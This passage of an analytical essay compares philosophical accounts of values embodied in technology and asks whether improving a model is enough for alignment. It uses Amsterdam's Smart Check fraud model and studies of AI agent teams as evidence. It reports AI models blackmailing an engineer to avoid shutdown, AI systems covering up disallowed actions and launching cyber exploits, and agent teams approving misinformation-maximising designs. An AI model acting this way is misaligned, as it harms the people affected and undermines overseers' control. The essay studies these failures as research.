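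Johnson and Verdicchio use Iron Dome, Israel's missile-defence system, to argue against van de Poel. Israelis may see it as defending Israeli lives, while other people see it as a tool of hegemony. Johnson and Verdicchio imagine that it intercepts every missile, as its designers intended, until Hamas finds a tactic that gets through and Israelis die. Although nobody has changed the code, they ask whether Hamas has now "disembedded" the value, and whether the system has come to embody harm to Israeli lives. They think it is better to say that people attribute different values to the system because its targets now behave differently.

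### How van de Poel could reply

The 2024 paper doesn't cite Johnson and Verdicchio, so any reply to them has to be reconstructed from van de Poel's own texts. Johnson and Verdicchio suspect that he locates values in code, though they find his article unclear on this. His definitions suggest that he doesn't, since he takes even a single artifact to include a plan for its use, and his definition for a whole system includes people and social rules. He would agree that the advertising code doesn't embody gender bias, but his reason would be that nobody designed it for bias. He could add that the network fails to embody equal treatment and that its designers have a duty to change it once they know this.

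For Iron Dome, van de Poel could appeal to the condition about normal circumstances. A dike still embodies safety even if one freak storm floods the land behind it. Likewise, a breach during an exceptional attack affects Iron Dome's realised value but not its embodied value.

This works for a single breach, but if the new tactic becomes the usual one, the system no longer protects lives in normal circumstances. It therefore no longer embodies the value of protecting them, even though its code hasn't changed. Van de Poel can accept this without contradiction, just as a key can stop opening a door because somebody has changed the lock. But it would be a large concession, because whether a design embodies a value would then depend partly on how other people behave and on who decides which circumstances are normal.

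Johnson and Verdicchio's argument from the nature of code is less convincing. Ink isn't social either, yet few people object to saying that a statute contains a prohibition. A statute's meaning depends on readers and courts, and code depends on users and institutions in much the same way. Johnson and Verdicchio also accept that a team of engineers may usefully agree to treat a line of code as an instance of a value. They object mainly to talking this way in public, because they think it misleads people.

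### Good reasons and what people care about

The deeper disagreement is about what value is. Van de Poel ties it to good reasons for valuing something, while Johnson and Verdicchio tie it to what people regard as important. If officials, ministers and most voters in the Netherlands had all thought it fair to treat people with dual nationality as more likely to commit fraud, Van de Poel could still say that they were wrong. Johnson and Verdicchio could report that the accused families disagreed and explain why each group saw the system as it did, but their definition gives them no way to say who was right. That is a serious gap for anyone who must decide whether to keep using such a system. However, their approach does guard against presenting one group's priorities as good reasons that everybody has.

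The pragmatist account brings van de Poel closer to them, because it treats values as partly a product of practice. Kudina and van de Poel call the relation between technology and values "co-productive". But on this account values are still more than opinions, because a value has to help solve the problem people face, and whether it does depends largely on facts outside their beliefs.

Both views imply that rewriting code is often not enough. Van de Poel might have the social network add a technical norm for showing job advertisements to women and men equally, and then keep checking the results. Johnson and Verdicchio would pay more attention to the auction, the advertisers and the women who never saw the advertisement. Those women weren't users of the advertising system, so a design team could easily forget to consult them. Johnson and Verdicchio also warn lawmakers that terms such as "manipulation"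 and "unacceptable" risk have no fixed meaning.

The two views would differ most over certification. On van de Poel's account, an inspector could certify before launch that a system embodies fairness, provided the certificate specified what fairness meant and the conditions of use. The inspector could withdraw the certificate if either changed. Johnson and Verdicchio would probably object that the certificate presents particular people's judgement as a property of the product.

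## Whether improving the model is enough

Kudina and van de Poel say almost nothing about value alignment. They cite Iason Gabriel's article *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) once, to support the point that the technical and normative sides of AI are always intertwined. The natural inference from their framework is that aligning the model isn't enough, because the same model can serve people well in one system and harm them in another.

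The opposing, model-centred view is that fairness or alignment is mainly a property of the model and is best secured by improving it. Working on the model has practical advantages. Developers can test a model on thousands of cases and retrain it before it affects anybody, which isn't possible with a political climate. They can also send a repaired model to every office that uses it, whereas institutions have to be changed office by office. But developers can't foresee every situation, so this view depends on training carrying over to situations it didn't cover.

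### How far training carries over

Some of the best evidence that training can carry over comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its researchers had found that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of training this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations cut the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

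They then tried training on examples in which a user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. This matched the best results of training on the temptations themselves with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a broader automated audit. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's published statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

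AI can now do some of this work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports that AI agents devised training methods against ten failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. This strengthens the model-centred view because it suggests that improving models will become cheaper. However, Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks already measure, whereas a benefits office has no agreed benchmark for fairness until somebody chooses between the conflicting metrics.

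Somebody also has to choose the model's values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a specification of how they should behave, then gave them the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on the specification. Good training can therefore instill a poor choice of values as effectively as a good one.

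There is also evidence that training often fails to carry over to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues found that training directly on situations like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits, so the better score could hide a remaining problem. They also think the blackmail arose because Anthropic had done nearly all its earlier safety training in ordinary chats, and this training didn't carry over to work with tools. Lindsey, writing on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly. According to Lindsey, AI systems including Claude have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions.

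The two reports are compatible, since some methods can carry over well even if most don't. Kutasov and colleagues say their tests cover a limited set of situations, so good behaviour in the developer's tests is only partial evidence of good behaviour in a particular office. That is a reason to test the model where people will use it, though the best fix may still be more training.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

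Amsterdam tried to build a fair model for much the same task as in Kudina and van de Poel's welfare-fraud example. Its system, Smart Check, was meant to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. The city hoped the model would avoid bias, outperform its caseworkers, and let it investigate fewer people while rejecting a higher share of them. Reporters spent eight months testing the model for Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing data on individuals, so it ran the reporters' tests itself and sent them the totals.

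The model was an "explainable boosting machine", designed so that people can understand its predictions. It calculated a risk score from 15 features of each application. These features did not include gender or ethnic background, but the designers knew that some could act as proxies for them. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home.

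Because these investigations could hurt people, the city wanted to spread the burden of wrongful ones evenly across groups. It therefore chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. It decided against equalising the share of each group's flags that were wrong, because it thought that measure had more to do with efficiency than with the effect on vulnerable groups.

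| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 17.68% | 13.70% |

The third row is the product of the first two, apart from rounding. The model flagged about 530 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, 177 of them wrongly, and about 346 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, 137 of them wrongly. It was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the city's measure, but against Dutch applicants by the measure the city decided against, because flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong.

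Lighthouse Reports also says that the model flagged 43.88% of blameless non-Dutch applicants and 25.86% of blameless Dutch applicants. Together, the figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data deserved investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch. Such a difference makes fairness measures conflict. But officials had decided who deserved investigation, and the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation, so some of the difference may come from the officials' judgement.

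The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts checked the applications the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and overall it was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were. The caseworkers were also biased, in that they wrongly investigated women more often than men, and people with only Dutch nationality apparently more often than people with another nationality.

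To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data. Among applicants who had deserved investigation, it gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less. Among those who had not, it did the opposite. This almost equalised the share of people wrongly flagged in the two groups, but it widened the gap between them in how often flags were wrong. It also widened the gap between parents and other applicants. Full-time parents had already been more likely to be wrongly flagged.

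From June to August 2023, the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications, this time with real consequences. The bias reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and flagged applications were hardly more likely to deserve investigation than those the caseworkers had picked.

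The city announced in late November 2023 that it would shelve the pilot. A companion article, Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, says the city shelved the whole project in the fall of 2024, but also says this happened nearly a year after the reporting began. The reporters filed their first request in January 2023, so the 2024 date may be an error, and late 2023 seems more likely.

Kudina and van de Poel could point out that the result depended on choices outside the model. The city had to decide which kind of error mattered most, and the harm of a wrongful flag depended on what investigators could do to people. The training data came from officials' past decisions. The city also consulted a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the project, but it went ahead with the pilot, a decision that no fairness metric could have settled.

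A defender of the model-centred view could reply that Smart Check was simply a poor model. More than half of the cases in its training data deserved investigation, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the people they screened. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold for a flag was too low and the city could easily have raised it. Both are technical faults. Since the caseworkers were biased too, abandoning the model didn't guarantee fair treatment.

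The reply is convincing about the number of investigations, but a higher threshold might not have removed the new bias, which Lighthouse Reports finds harder to explain. The case shows that a model can pass a fairness test on one set of applications and fail it on the next, but not that a better model would also have failed. No one can say whether the pilot treated people less fairly than caseworkers would have in those months, because the model had completely replaced their screening.

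### Teams of AI agents

Both the applications and the stakes changed between Amsterdam's test and its pilot. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report a better-controlled experiment in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They gave the same 12 tasks to a single Claude Opus 4.1 agent and to a team of Claude Opus 4.1 agents with different roles. If alignment were only a property of the model, the single agent and the team should have produced similar results.

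In ten tasks the AI wrote a consultant's proposal for a client, such as a regional bank that wanted higher profits. Each task came from a real case in which a US federal agency had acted against a company, so the AI could satisfy the client unethically. In the other two tasks the AI wrote software. One program recommended news articles, and false stories attracted more views. The other decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging them.

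On average, the teams served the business goal better than single agents did but behaved less ethically. Another language model graded the proposals against Claude's constitution on a scale from 1 to 7, and single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused more often and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. Without the refusals, the gap was 2.27 points.

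Shen and colleagues also had crowdworkers rate 74 of the proposals without knowing whether a team had written them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the crowdworkers gave single agents 0.72 and teams 0.38, while the grading model gave them 0.85 and 0.42. The model's ratings somewhat exaggerated the gap, but it was also large in the crowdworkers' ratings. This suggests that the model's ratings broadly match ordinary judgement, but it doesn't show whether they would match the judgement of ethicists.

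The transcripts suggest two causes. One is that ethical constraints got lost when a manager agent split the work into narrow tasks. An agent that only had to produce financial projections didn't consider ethics, whereas single agents saw the whole problem and always did. In the news task, single agents usually added fixed safeguards, such as a filter for headlines in capital letters, and teams almost never did.

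The other cause is failed coordination. Some agents raised ethical concerns by email, but their colleagues ignored the concerns and left those agents out of later emails. In one run of the news task, a coding agent asked another to approve a strategy that maximised misinformation. The second agent had written a more balanced algorithm itself but approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict.

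These results fit the sociotechnical view well because the same model behaved differently when the work around it changed. But results from other models favour the model-centred view. With Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model, the ethics gap on a scale from 0 to 1 shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 in the consultancy tasks and from 0.154 to 0.007 in the sepsis task. In the news task, single agents and teams both became more ethical, but the gap of 0.142 between them didn't shrink.

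OpenAI's models didn't show the general pattern either. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in teams. When Shen and colleagues graded the GPT models against OpenAI's published specification, they found a difference between single agents and teams in only some scenarios, including the one about the bank. Teams of GPT-5-mini were less effective than single agents because they had trouble following instructions such as sending emails in the right format. So working in a team doesn't always make AI less ethical, and the size of the effect depends partly on the model.

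Better training may explain the improvement in Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues say their findings guided most of the changes in Anthropic's alignment training data between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, though Shen and colleagues didn't test whether those changes closed the gap. In the consultancy tasks, teams of Opus 4.5 agents scored about 0.5 higher on ethics than teams of Opus 4.1 agents, but a single Opus 4.5 agent scored only 0.066 higher than a single Opus 4.1 agent, which wasn't a significant difference. A developer who tested only single agents would have missed both the fault in the Opus 4.1 teams and its repair. So even if developers make most repairs in the model, they need to measure the behaviour of the whole team.

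### Proposals for aligning whole systems

Shen and colleagues propose that developers test teams of agents separately from the models in them, and divide the work so that ethical constraints reach every agent. They also suggest monitor agents and constraints on the team as a whole, but leave both to future research. Such a constraint could be what van de Poel calls a technical norm, for instance a requirement that the manager agent copy the client's legal duties into every task it hands out.

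They tested some simpler measures, but adding basic forms of review didn't close the gap. They also sampled 90 teams with different structures, sizes, roles and connections, and these features had little effect on the gap. These results are evidence that another reviewer or a new chain of command won't be enough. The agents' instructions made more difference, and teams behaved more ethically when more of their agents had benign instructions rather than instructions to ignore ethics. Carrying constraints into every task is more promising because it addresses a cause found in the transcripts, but it still needs a test.

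As another safeguard, Lindsey's team is working on monitors that read a model's internal activity, which could catch misaligned reasoning that the model doesn't write down. Anthropic already uses such monitors, but Lindsey says the underlying tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence. A monitor looking for signs of bad intent may also find nothing wrong if an agent behaves badly because nobody passed on an ethical constraint. A constraint on the agent's whole team might prevent that failure, but it would do less against an agent that deliberately evaded it, so a careful developer would probably want both safeguards.

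Neither proposal changes the rules that people follow. The arrangement for testing Smart Check changed them on a small scale by letting outsiders examine a public agency's model without seeing private data. Lighthouse Reports thinks it could become a template for audits. It worked in Amsterdam, but it took a lot of time and required trusting the city, which couldn't exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. Such an audit can reveal unfair treatment, but someone else needs the power to stop it.

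### The missing experiment

Neither the Amsterdam case nor the teams of agents show what happens when an agency changes its human institutions but keeps the model fixed. Amsterdam reweighted its model and then used it on new applications. Shen and colleagues kept the model fixed, but their teams had no human officials and no applicants who could object or appeal. Their results support the general idea that a model's surroundings matter, but don't show how much a right of reply or an independent appeal would achieve.

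Shen and colleagues compared two models, each working alone and in teams, and a similar design could test whether improving the model is enough. A city could randomly assign one of two fraud models, one better than the other on the chosen fairness measure, to each of several benefits offices. Half of the offices using each model would let applicants see the evidence and answer it before an investigation began, and the other half would keep their existing rules. Researchers would count how many blameless people each office investigated and how many lost income. If the better model helped about equally under both sets of rules and the rules themselves made little difference, the model-centred view would gain support. If the right of reply prevented more harm than the better model did, the city would have good reason to change its rules before paying for another round of reweighting.
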